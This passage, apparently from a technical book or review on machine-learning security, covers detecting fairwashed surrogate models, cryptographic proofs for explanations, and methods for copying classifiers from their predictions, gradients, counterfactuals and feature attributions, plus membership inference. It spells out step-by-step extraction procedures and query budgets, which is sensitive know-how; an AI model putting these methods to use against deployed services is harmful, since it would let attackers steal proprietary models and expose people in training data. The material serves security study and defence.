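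For each group, let α be the share of the target's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and β the share of the target's refusals that the surrogate wrongly approves. If the target approves a share p of the group, the surrogate approves

α·p + β·(1 − p).

When α and β are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

gap in S = (α − β) × gap in T.

α − β is less than 1 unless the match is perfect, so even an honestly built surrogate with equal error rates understates the gap. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.05, a 20-point gap appears as 18 points. An auditor therefore can't treat every understated gap as evidence of dishonesty.

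A fairwashed surrogate makes different errors in each group. Take two groups of equal size, where the target approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B:

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| α in group A | 95% | 90% |
| β in group A | 5% | 0% |
| α in group B | 95% | 100% |
| β in group B | 5% | 10% |
| Overall fidelity | 95% | 94% |
| Apparent gap | 18 points | 8 points |

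Overall fidelity is almost the same, and group B's fidelity is 95% in both cases. But the fairwashed surrogate wrongly refuses people only in group A and wrongly approves people only in group B. FRAUD-Detect compares the groups' error patterns using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In tests on three data sets, this divergence could be more than 0.6 higher for fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones.

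Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested the case where a company knows about the detector and tries to evade it. The surrogates that escaped detection still had gaps of more than 10 points, which the researchers count as a failure to fairwash. But whether fairwashing failed depends on the target model's gap. The COMPAS models in the 2021 fairwashing study had gaps of 24 to 28 points, so a surrogate with a gap of 11 points would still hide more than half of the target's gap.

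FRAUD-Detect also needs a threshold. Balagopalan and colleagues found that honestly built surrogates can make very different errors in different groups, so a low threshold would lead to false accusations against some honest companies. And it can't detect a surrogate that matches the target's decisions perfectly but gives the wrong reasons, because there are no errors to compare.

### Proving where an explanation came from

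Cryptography can prevent a company from explaining one model while using another. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that does this for LIME explanations:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model's parameters. The string reveals nothing about the parameters, but the lender can't later claim that it belongs to a different model.
2. A customer submits an application and a random number. The lender combines this number with one it committed to earlier and uses the result to generate LIME's samples, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
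3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the lender calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model without revealing the parameters.
4. The customer checks the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on fully connected neural networks and random forests, using three standard data sets. For neural networks with standard LIME, the lender's server took at most 1.5 minutes to generate a proof, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The lender also has to disclose the model's architecture but can keep the parameters secret.

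The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but the resulting explanation can still fit the target badly. The explanation can also be empty if the applicant is so far from the boundary between approval and refusal that every sample gets the same decision, because LIME then has no differences to explain. Yadav and colleagues propose a variant that first looks for the nearest point with the opposite decision and explains the model there.

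A proof about one explanation is also weak evidence of how the lender treats whole groups. For claims about groups, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to its model before receiving the auditor's fresh sample of records, so it cannot tailor the model to them.

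## Copying a model from its predictions

A surrogate that matches the target model's predictions for the wrong reasons can mislead an auditor, but it may suit an attacker, who often wants only the predictions. How hard the target is to copy depends on how much information the service returns for each query and on what the attacker already knows about the target's form and training data.

### Solving for the parameters

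The three queries to the invented lender were a small example of equation solving, which works when the service returns probabilities and the attacker knows the target is a logistic model. Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several two-class data sets and recovered each one from d + 1 queries, an average of 41 and at most 113. Each copy made the same decision as its target on every test input. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so a copy would have cost less than 10 cents.

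A logistic model with c classes has c(d + 1) unknowns, because each class has an intercept and d weights. Tramèr and colleagues fitted surrogates to the returned probabilities by minimising a loss, as in ordinary training, and c(d + 1) queries were enough for a perfect match. The largest model took 650 queries. For a model with 530 unknowns, half that many queries gave 99.96% fidelity on test records, since each answer contained five probabilities. For the most common type of multi-class model, d + 1 exact answers would be enough in principle, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear in the inputs.

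The same fitting works for small neural networks, but it can produce parameters that don't quite reproduce the target. For networks with 20 hidden units (the intermediate values a network calculates between input and output), fidelity passed 99.9% after 5,410 queries on average. Matching the target on every tested input took about ten times as many queries.

A copy can also help an attacker recover private training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognised 40 people from photographs and had 412,160 unknown parameters. They sent a tenth as many queries as there were parameters, and the copy's probabilities differed from the target's by only about 0.001. They then searched the copy for the image it would most confidently assign to each person. The resulting faces looked the same as those from a search that used the target's own parameters. Searching by querying the target directly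 would have taken about 800,000 queries, roughly 20 times as many as making the copy.

### Finding the branches of a tree

A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so the attacker has no equations to solve. But each leaf of the tree has a different confidence score, and Tramèr and colleagues used these scores to identify the leaves. Suppose an applicant with an income of 50, on a scale from 0 to 100, gets "approve" with a confidence of 0.913. The attacker changes only the income and gets 0.742 at 0 and 0.886 at 100, so the tree must split on income somewhere on each side of 50. The attacker finds the thresholds, say 40 and 60, by repeatedly halving the range on each side, then does the same for the other inputs and repeats the search from each new leaf.

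The search misses splits between leaves that give identical answers, as happened with the steak survey tree. But BigML, a company that hosted such trees, accepted queries with inputs missing. Evaluation stopped at the first split that needed a missing input, and BigML returned the score stored there. An attacker could start with an empty query and reconstruct the tree from the top down.

| Tree | Leaves | Different answers | Complete inputs only | With missing inputs |
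|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 92.45% (3,652 queries) | 100% (4,013 queries) |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20% (42,324 queries) | 99.70% (21,808 queries) |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 100% (101,057 queries) | 100% (29,609 queries) |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 100% (1,722 queries) | 100% (1,150 queries) |

The percentages measure fidelity on test records. Leaving inputs blank helped more than any refinement of the search, even though BigML presumably allowed it for the convenience of ordinary customers.

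Tramèr and colleagues ran most of these tests on their own computers, but they also attacked the live services of BigML and Amazon, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying the German credit tree from BigML took 631 seconds, most of it spent waiting for answers. Amazon's service used logistic models but first sorted each numerical input into bins, and it did not disclose the bins' edges. They found the edges by looking for values where the output changed, then solved for the weights as usual. For a model that predicted income from census data, this took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. All the copies matched their targets on every tested input. These results apply to the services as they were in early 2016, when four of the five they reviewed returned confidence scores.

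### Why labels cost more

Suppose the invented lender returns only "approve" or "reject". With debt at 0, it approves applicants whose income is above 1. An attacker who knows that the cut-off lies between −4 and 4 can repeatedly halve that range, as in the audit of an income cut-off. After 13 queries, the remaining range is less than 0.001 wide. Finding the cut-off for debt, with income at 0, takes another 13. The two cut-offs determine the line between approval and rejection, x1 − x2 = 1. After these 26 queries, the attacker still knows slightly less than they would have learned from three queries that returned probabilities. The attacker cannot work out the lender's probabilities from labels alone, because the doubled surrogate described earlier makes the same decisions with different probabilities.

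Lowd and Meek had already published an attack on linear classifiers that uses searches of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues found that it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. Tramèr's group also tried retraining, which repeats the usual loop of querying and fitting but picks new inputs close to the surrogate's boundary between classes. The table compares the average number of queries with and without probabilities.

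| Target | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic model | 41 (exact) | 827 (over 99% fidelity) |
| Multi-class logistic model | 260 (exact) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2% on test records) |

Retraining borrows from active learning, in which a learner chooses examples and sends them to an "oracle", usually a human expert, to be labelled. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, point out that in model stealing the target takes the place of the expert. Choosing inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary saves queries because the surrogate can already predict the target's answers elsewhere, but this only works if that boundary is roughly in the right place. This method clearly beat random queries for the logistic models but made little difference for the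 neural networks at the numbers of queries tested.

### Copying image classifiers with unrelated data

Random inputs worked well on those small networks, but they fail on image classifiers. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) sent 100,000 images of random noise to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The copy matched the target's predictions on 10.6% of real test images, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. The target rarely assigned noise to some of the classes, so the copy could not learn to recognise them.

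An attacker who has no images suited to the target's task can query it with unrelated ones. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz did this in *Knockoff Nets* (2019), using public photographs. A traffic-sign classifier still outputs a prediction for a picture of a dog, and that prediction reveals something about how it responds to shapes and colours. Their method used the public collection's category labels to decide which pictures to send. Pal and colleagues needed no labels for the 120,000 pictures they used from ImageNet, a large public collection.

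Their method, ActiveThief, starts with a random batch of pictures, trains a surrogate on the target's answers, and uses the surrogate to choose the next batch. One way of choosing is to take the pictures with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ_j p_j · ln p_j,

where p_j is the surrogate's probability for class j. With two classes, a picture that splits the surrogate 50–50 has an entropy of 0.69, while one it classifies with 99% confidence has an entropy of 0.06. Other strategies pick the pictures whose predicted probabilities differ most from those already queried, or those that need the smallest change to flip the surrogate's label.

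These strategies helped less than one might expect. With 10,000 queries and labels only, the best strategy beat random selection by 5.0 percentage points for traffic signs, 4.2 for handwritten digits and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Access to probabilities made a larger difference for traffic signs and CIFAR-10:

| Target's task | 10,000 queries, labels | 10,000 queries, probabilities | 30,000 queries, labels |
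|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Traffic signs | 72.7% | 86.9% | 86.7% |

In all three cases, an attacker who saw only labels needed about three times as many queries to do as well as one who saw probabilities. In the earlier attacks, which aimed for a near-exact copy, the factor was 20 to 100.

The attackers in this table used the same network design as the target. In tests on text classifiers, using a different design lowered fidelity by at most about four points. For traffic signs, it could lower fidelity by as much as eight points, when the copy had twice as many convolution blocks as the target.

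An attacker who has no images at all can train another network, called a generator, to make them. In a common design, the surrogate S tries to match the target T while the generator G looks for inputs where the two still disagree:

min over S, max over G, of the average difference between T(G(r)) and S(G(r)),

where r is random noise that the generator turns into an image. To improve its images, the generator needs to know how the target's output changes with each pixel. Query access doesn't reveal this directly, so the attacker has to estimate it from additional queries. About a third of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used no real data, and nearly all of those relied on confidence scores in at least some of their experiments.

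### Accurate copies that miss the target's mistakes

Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. They sent it 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a network on its predictions. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on ImageNet's own labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity using each model's five most likely classes.

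| Training labels | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| The target's answers | 94.26% | 96.24% |

The 1.3 million queries raised fidelity by only 1.1 percentage points. Most of the copy's agreement with the target came from both networks being good at the same task. The copy was also slightly more accurate than the network trained without queries, but its 96% fidelity is weak evidence about whether it reproduces the target's particular mistakes.

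Jagielski and colleagues argue that training itself limits fidelity. In their clothing experiment, copies trained on the target's own data agreed with the target on 93.7% of test images when they used its random seeds and 93.4% when they used different ones. Fixing the seeds hardly helped because graphics processors don't always carry out calculations in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow during training. The copies agreed with the target most often on typical examples of each class and tended to be least reliable on unusual ones.

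That ceiling doesn't apply to every network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, which left it wrong about 15% of the time. They then trained a second network of the same design on the first one's answers to hundreds of thousands of other images. The copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of test images, so it must have learned most of the original's mistakes.

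The method fell well short for larger networks. Stanton and colleagues trained a 56-layer network to imitate another of the same design on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The two networks agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images. The copy was large enough to match its target exactly, because it could have used the same parameters.

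One possible explanation is that the copy had not seen enough answers to tell which function to learn. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of adding or altering images, this time with a group of five networks as the target, but agreement never rose above about 86%. The copies often failed to match the target even on their training images. With one combination of rotations, flips and colour changes, a copy of a single network agreed with that network on only 60% of the copy's training images. More varied images gave the copy more information about the target but also made the answers harder to fit.

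A further experiment points to the training process as the main obstacle. Stanton and colleagues trained a 20-layer copy from a starting point that mixed the target's final parameters with random ones:

start = λ · (target's parameters) + (1 − λ) · (random parameters).

With λ at 0.25 or less, the copy settled on a poor match. With λ at 0.375, it reached nearly 100% agreement on the training images. So a nearly perfect solution exists, and training reaches it when it starts nearby but not when it starts at random. Increasing training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. An attacker can't start close to the solution without already having much of what they want to steal.

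Copies with lower fidelity were sometimes more accurate. The 56-layer copy was more accurate than its target when trained on few images, but it lost this advantage as training on more images made its predictions match the target's more closely. An attacker who needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target needs another method.

### Calculating the weights of a small network

For some small networks, the attacker can calculate the parameters directly. The method works on networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, a common type that outputs max(0, v) for an input v. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its output follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, then continues at a different slope. The attacker can calculate that unit's weights from the position of the bend and the change in slope there.

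Take an invented network with one hidden unit:

f(x1, x2) = 3 · max(0, 2·x1 − 6·x2 − 4).

With x2 at 0, the output is flat up to x1 = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The attacker can find the bend by measuring the slope on each side and calculating where the two lines meet. At the bend, the slope changes by 6 in the x1 direction and by 18 in the x2 direction, so the second weight is three times the size of the first. When both inputs increase together, the slope changes by 12, the difference between 18 and 6, so the weights have opposite signs. The attacker can't distinguish the network from 6 · max(0, x1 − 3·x2 − 2), but doesn't need to, because the two give the same output for every input.

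Jagielski and colleagues used this idea to attack networks with one hidden layer. After finding the weights of each hidden unit, they only had to solve a set of linear equations for the final layer. On handwritten digits, they copied networks of 12,500 parameters with about 150,000 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. For networks of 100,000 parameters, they needed about 1.2 million queries and fidelity was 99.98%. The attack doesn't require realistic images. Adding a final round of training kept fidelity above 99% for networks of 400,000 parameters, and every adversarial example made with copies improved this way also fooled the originals. In a similar test by Pal and colleagues, less than 60% of the adversarial examples made with learned copies of a digit classifier fooled the original, although the two studies used different methods and altered the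 images by different amounts.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to networks with several hidden layers. They compared the attack to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where someone tries to work out a secret key by choosing messages and seeing how a cipher encrypts them. Neural networks, unlike ciphers, are built to be accurate rather than to resist such attacks. The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to work out the second layer's inputs, and continues layer by layer through the last one.

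Carlini and colleagues measure success by how far the outputs differ. A copy S is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to a target T on a set of inputs if

Pr[|T(x) − S(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Setting δ to 0 covers the whole set, so ε becomes the largest possible error. They needed about 370,000 queries to copy a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, and the largest error was below 10⁻¹². For a network with a single hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, they needed about 3 million queries, and the largest error was about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The earlier attack gets nearly all test labels right, but when they ran it on a network of this size, its largest error was about 34, which is far from functional equivalence.

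These attacks need much more than ordinary query access. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can send any input, and receives the raw output calculated to 64-bit precision. Jagielski and colleagues say their attack fails if the service returns only labels or alters its probabilities. The networks these attacks copy are also tiny compared with the 193-million-parameter classifier, which Jagielski and colleagues could copy only by training.

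No attack can be efficient against every network. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that output zero everywhere except in a tiny region, which an attacker can find only by searching. If each input can take p values, a network with 3k hidden units can have a nonzero region that takes on the order of p^k queries to find. With the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image, that is about 17 million queries for nine hidden units and about 10²⁴ for 30. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, but an owner could build one on purpose.

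### Comparing attacks

On CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues reached 77.3% fidelity with 10,000 queries, while Jagielski and colleagues reached 94.0% with 4,000. Both attackers saw probabilities, but Pal's had only unrelated pictures and Jagielski's had all 50,000 of the target's training images, without their labels. The target networks also differed, so these results don't show that the second method is better.

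In their 2025 review of how model-stealing attacks are compared, Oliynyk and colleagues propose comparing attacks only when the attackers have similar knowledge and abilities. They sort the attacker's data into four kinds: data from the same distribution as the target's training data, other data on the same subject, unrelated data, and no real data. They also record whether the service returns labels, scores or explanations, whether the attacker uses the target's architecture, and how many queries the attacker sends.

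When Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers in this way, they could compare only a small fraction of the attacks with one another. A quarter of the possible combinations had appeared in only one or two papers, and some had not appeared at all. Few papers stated their assumptions about the attacker, and some stated assumptions that their experiments didn't follow, so Oliynyk's team had to work out most of the assumptions from the experiments.

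Earlier work overlooked the advantage many attackers gain by starting with a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images, rather than training their surrogate from scratch. If that collection resembles the target's data, the surrogate needs to learn much less from the target, so the number of queries makes the attack look more efficient than it is.

Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues found that fidelity is also called "agreement", "similarity" and "extraction accuracy", and a reader could easily mistake the last for task accuracy.

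Even when the conditions match, a fidelity figure needs a baseline, because two good models agree on most inputs without any copying. One baseline is the network that Jagielski and colleagues trained on ImageNet's own labels. Stanton and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they train a second copy in exactly the same way but on the answers of a different target, then measure how often it agrees with the first target. Only the real copy's additional agreement counts as evidence that it learned something specific to its target. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, copies of a different target often agreed with the first target nearly as much as its own copies did.

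## Copying a model from its explanations

A lender that refuses an application may explain why, by choice or because the law requires it. An attacker can also apply and receive such explanations. They usually contain information that the decision alone does not, and the attacker can use it to train a copy of the lender's model.

To find out how much an explanation helps, researchers have to compare the same attacker with and without it. In their 2026 review of 25 attacks that use explanations, Oksuz and colleagues call the difference marginal leakage. If M measures how well an attack A succeeds, for example by the copy's fidelity, then

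marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q),

where o is the target's ordinary output, e the explanation, K what the attacker already knows, and Q the query budget. If 1,000 explained decisions give a copy with 90% fidelity and 1,000 unexplained ones give 84%, the marginal leakage is 6 percentage points. Many studies don't isolate this difference because they also change how the attacker chooses queries or trains the copy.

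### Gradients

Some services explain an output by giving its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. For an image classifier, they often show the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the output most.

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. The invented lender's log-odds are z = −1 + x1 − x2, so their gradient is (1, −1) for every applicant. If the lender returns the gradient of the probability p instead, the attacker divides it by p(1 − p) to get the weights. At (0, 0), p is 0.269 and the gradient is (0.197, −0.197). Dividing by 0.269 × 0.731 gives the weights 1 and −1, and the log-odds of 0.269 give the intercept, −1. The attacker needs one query instead of the three required without gradients. For a logistic model with 784 inputs, one query would replace 785.

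*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to networks with one layer of hidden ReLU units. The attack in the previous section finds a unit's weights from the change in slope where the unit switches on or off, but it has to measure the slope separately for each input variable. A gradient gives all these slopes at once. For the network f = 3 · max(0, 2·x1 − 6·x2 − 4), a query at (3, 0) returns an output of 6 and a gradient of (6, −18). An attacker who knows that the network has one hidden unit can work out from these three numbers that f = max(0, 6·x1 − 18·x2 − 12), which is the same function.

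With h hidden units, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a random line through the input space.
2. Find two points on the line with different gradients, and keep halving the distance between them until they probably lie on either side of a single bend.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The result is the weights of the unit that causes the bend, up to a plus or minus sign.
4. Repeat until all h units have turned up, then solve a set of linear equations to find the signs.

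An attacker who sees gradients as well as outputs can copy the network with on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs, d. With outputs alone, the attacker needs on the order of dh queries or more, because the network has dh + h parameters and each output is a single number. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. An output and its gradient together contain 785 numbers, so even with gradients the attacker needs about 100 queries.

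The proof assumes that the service returns exact gradients and that no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the other units' weights. This excludes any network with more hidden units than inputs. For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs, by minimising

‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖² + λ · (error in the outputs),

where λ sets the balance between the two. When the target was a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. For the same type of network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 100 and 10,000. Gradients helped less with two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where they cut the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy by a factor of ten. They helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. All these results measure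 task accuracy, so they don't show how often the copies repeated their targets' mistakes.

Part of the reduction in queries comes from counting each gradient as one query. A gradient for a digit image contains at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840. An attacker who pays by the query pays the same however many numbers each query returns.

Gradients also make random inputs more useful. When Milli and colleagues queried the digit network with random noise, a copy made from 10 gradient queries reached 84% accuracy, while one made from 10,000 ordinary queries reached 71%.

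An attacker without real images can also use gradients to train a generator of artificial ones. MEGEX, an attack by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, takes these gradients directly from the explanations, so it doesn't need the extra queries that the generator attacks described earlier use to estimate them. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an attack without explanations reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. MEGEX reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million, and 91.61% with 20 million. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, 2.5 million queries would cost $1,250 and 20 million would cost $10,000. Even with explanations, the attack needs enough queries for the model's owner to notice.

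### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what would have led to approval, so an attacker can use it to locate the boundary between the two decisions. A second invented lender scores applicants on income (x1) and savings (x2) and approves those on one side of a straight line. It refuses an applicant at (2, 1) and says that the nearest point it would approve is (3, 3).

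The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The step from (2, 1) to (3, 3) is (1, 2), so the boundary is perpendicular to that direction and its equation is x1 + 2·x2 = c. It passes through (3, 3), so c = 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. The attacker has found the whole boundary with one query, whereas finding the first lender's boundary to within 0.001 from labels alone took 26. The same calculation works with any number of inputs, but it gives the attacker only the model's decisions, not its probabilities.

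This method depends on the lender returning the exact nearest point in straight-line distance. A lender might instead minimise the sum of the changes to income and savings, and so advise the applicant to change only savings, from 1 to 3.5. The step (0, 2.5) doesn't show the direction of the boundary, but the attacker still learns that (2, 3.5) lies on it. The lender would send a second applicant at (0, 0) to (0, 4.5), and the line through these two boundary points is again x1 + 2·x2 = 9. With d inputs, d suitable points are enough to recover the boundary.

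The calculation fails if the lender returns a point beyond the boundary, such as the record of a real customer at (4, 3). The attacker would then assume that the step (2, 2) is perpendicular to the boundary and conclude that the boundary is x1 + x2 = 7. The copy would refuse an applicant at (0, 5), whom the lender approves. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues proved in 2026 that a few well-chosen queries can recover a linear model exactly, but Oksuz and colleagues note that this result also assumes exact counterfactuals.

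Tools that produce counterfactuals often do more than search for the nearest point. DiCE, which Aïvodji and colleagues used in their 2020 study, is also designed to make its counterfactuals differ from one another. In one of their examples, a model classed a 33-year-old woman as earning at most $50,000 a year, and DiCE suggested a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and one hour less work per week. Such a point may lie well beyond the boundary, so Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on the counterfactuals instead of calculating the boundary from them. Each query gives the attacker two training examples, the original input and a counterfactual with the opposite label, which keeps the two classes balanced even when one decision is rare.

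They tested the attack on a neural network trained on census data to predict income. The table shows the copy's fidelity on test records.

| What the attacker knows about the training data | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | 89% | 94–95% |
| The distribution of each feature separately | 86% | about 93% |
| No distribution (uniform random inputs) | 82% | 84–86% |

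Knowing the network's design hardly helped the attacker. Fidelity was higher when the service returned several counterfactuals per query, and it tended to rise when the researchers set DiCE to make them more varied. Several varied counterfactuals give users a choice of ways to get approved, but they also show attackers more of the decision boundary.

As a baseline, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 labels without counterfactuals, and its fidelity was only 81%. This baseline looks weak, so counterfactuals may leak less extra information than the large gap suggests. The copy's task accuracy was 76.06%, and about 76% of people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so it may have given the same answer for nearly everyone. If so, an attacker could get 81% fidelity without learning anything about individual applicants, and the 84–86% in the last row is only a few points better.

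On the COMPAS data, the apparent benefit of counterfactuals ranges from about 8 to about 22 percentage points of fidelity, depending on how well the attacker without them trained the copy. With counterfactuals and 1,000 queries, fidelity was 92% to 94%. Without them, a copy trained on 1,192 labels had 71% fidelity when it used the target's design, but 85% when the attacker tried several other designs and kept the best.

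Training on counterfactuals can also put the boundary in the wrong place. If a lender approves incomes above 50, an applicant with an income of 20 gets a counterfactual of 50.1. A copy that sets its cut-off halfway between these two examples will put it at about 35. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (2024) describes DualCF, an attack by Wang, Qian and Miao that corrects this by having the attacker also request the counterfactual of the counterfactual. For 50.1 that would be about 49.9, so the attacker has examples just on either side of the lender's cut-off and sets the copy's at 50.

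Decision trees are especially vulnerable because their boundaries consist of exact thresholds. If a tree refuses an applicant with an income of 50 and approves incomes above 60, the nearest counterfactual reveals the threshold at once. Without the counterfactual, repeatedly halving the range between 50 and 100 would take 13 queries to find the threshold to within 0.01. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) used counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees and random forests. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the copies were functionally equivalent to the targets, and in many settings the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues. The counterfactual attack requires locally optimal counterfactuals, which no small change can bring closer to the original input without reversing the change in prediction.

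### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives less direct information about the boundary, but it can tell an attacker which input to change next. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, built an attack that uses explanations from LIME or from SHAP, which divides an output among the inputs using a method from game theory. The attacker sees only the predicted label and the explanation. The attack goes through these steps:

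1. Start with a few realistic records from each class.
2. Query the target on one of them and read off the most important features, usually the top three.
3. Change those features to create new inputs, and add them to a queue.
4. Query the next input in the queue, up to a limit for each class so that common classes don't use up the budget.
5. Train several copies on the labels and keep the one that best predicts labels held back from training.

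LIME's explanations make step 3 easier because they can include thresholds. In one example, a decision tree recommended oranges for a field with a humidity of 91.71, and LIME's explanation contained a humidity threshold near 88.5. The attacker's next query set humidity to 88.49, just across that threshold. SHAP gives only a score for each feature, so the attacker has to guess how far to move it and in which direction.

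The table compares AUTOLYCUS with the earlier attacks that its developers chose as baselines. The earlier attacks had 100% fidelity in every case. The Iris data describe 150 flowers of three species.

| Target | Explanation | Fidelity | Queries | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | LIME | 100% | 10 | 246 |
| Iris, logistic regression | LIME | 100% | 100 | 644 |
| Census income, logistic regression | SHAP | 99.8% | 1,000 | 1,485 |
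| Census income, decision tree | SHAP | 93.7% | 1,000 | 18,323 |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the explanations. The 1,485 queries come from the attack on Amazon's service, which also had to find the edges of hidden bins. Without bins, Tramèr and colleagues needed at most 113 queries to copy two-class logistic models when they saw probabilities, and 827 on average when they saw only labels. Apart from the explanations, AUTOLYCUS also sees only labels. The models differ, but the explanations may have saved few queries or none in the third row. For a logistic model of breast cancer, Oksuz and colleagues estimated a 6.4-fold saving over an attack for which nobody had reported the number of queries. In their 2026 review, they say that no such ratio can be established.

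The starting records also contributed to the quality of the copies. In the SHAP experiments, the attacker began with five records per class. On the breast cancer data, a copy trained only on those records was fairly good before the attacker sent any queries.

AUTOLYCUS does worse when many features matter. On the census data, a LIME-guided copy of a logistic regression reached at most 77% fidelity when the attacker changed only the most important feature, but 95% when the attacker used the top five. The attacker also missed some branches of the census decision tree when guided by LIME. For most mushroom classifiers, SHAP-guided copies were hardly better than copies trained on the starting records alone, probably because the top three features left out others that mattered. The attack fails on images if the explanation scores single pixels, since a single pixel has little influence on the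 result.

Counting only the attacker's queries also leaves out the model runs needed to produce each explanation. In the timing test described earlier, LIME queried its target 5,000 times to explain one prediction. If a service did the same for 1,000 explained queries, it would run its own model about five million times and give the attacker a summary of the results.

An attacker can also train a copy to reproduce the explanations themselves. Yan and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using the same training design with and without the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues consider this a cleaner test of how much additional information the explanations leak. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points for handwritten digits and 1.53 for clothing, but by up to 9.25 for CIFAR-10 and 7.45 for CIFAR-100.

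Switching off the explanation service doesn't completely remove this advantage. Attackers can produce their own explanations from the target's predictions, and in a later study by Yan and colleagues, these explanations preserved part of the benefit. However, the attackers then have to pay for the queries that the service would otherwise have made.

### Why more detail does not always leak more

The studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed don't support ranking explanations by their level of detail to decide which ones owners should withhold. An exact counterfactual from the second lender reveals the whole boundary with only two numbers. A chart that ranks 100 inputs by importance looks much more informative, but it contains neither the weights nor the position of the boundary.

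An explanation's usefulness to an attacker depends on whether it preserves the information that the particular attack uses. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of an input to make a saliency map less noisy. Milli and colleagues found that it helped their attack practically as much as raw gradients did. SmoothGrad also helped the MEGEX attack with pictures of clothing and house numbers, but less with CIFAR-10. Whether such processing protects a model can therefore depend on the attack and the data set.

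More detailed explanations leak more about a model when the added detail is the kind an attack needs. For example, extra counterfactuals give the attacker more points near the model's decision boundary. To measure the risk, the model's owner has to test the explanation they plan to release against attacks that could use it, while holding the attacker's other knowledge constant.

### What a published surrogate reveals about people

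Explanations can reveal information about the people in the training data as well as about the model. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was used to train the target model. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, finding out that a person's record was used would reveal their diagnosis.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tried to identify training records by how far each record was from its counterfactual. Oksuz and colleagues report that, in one test on credit data, the attack found 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who weren't. On several other combinations of data and counterfactual method, it did little better than guessing.

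An owner might instead publish a global surrogate, such as a readable decision tree that summarises the whole model. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022) found that such a surrogate can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does. The leakage depended on how faithful the surrogate was and how closely it fitted its own training records.

This can happen with a large tree. Suppose the hospital builds its surrogate from patient records, and one branch applies only to people aged 51 who weigh between 93 and 94 kilograms and take two particular drugs. A neighbour who fits this description was quite possibly in the data, because the algorithm probably wouldn't have created such a narrow branch without a similar record.

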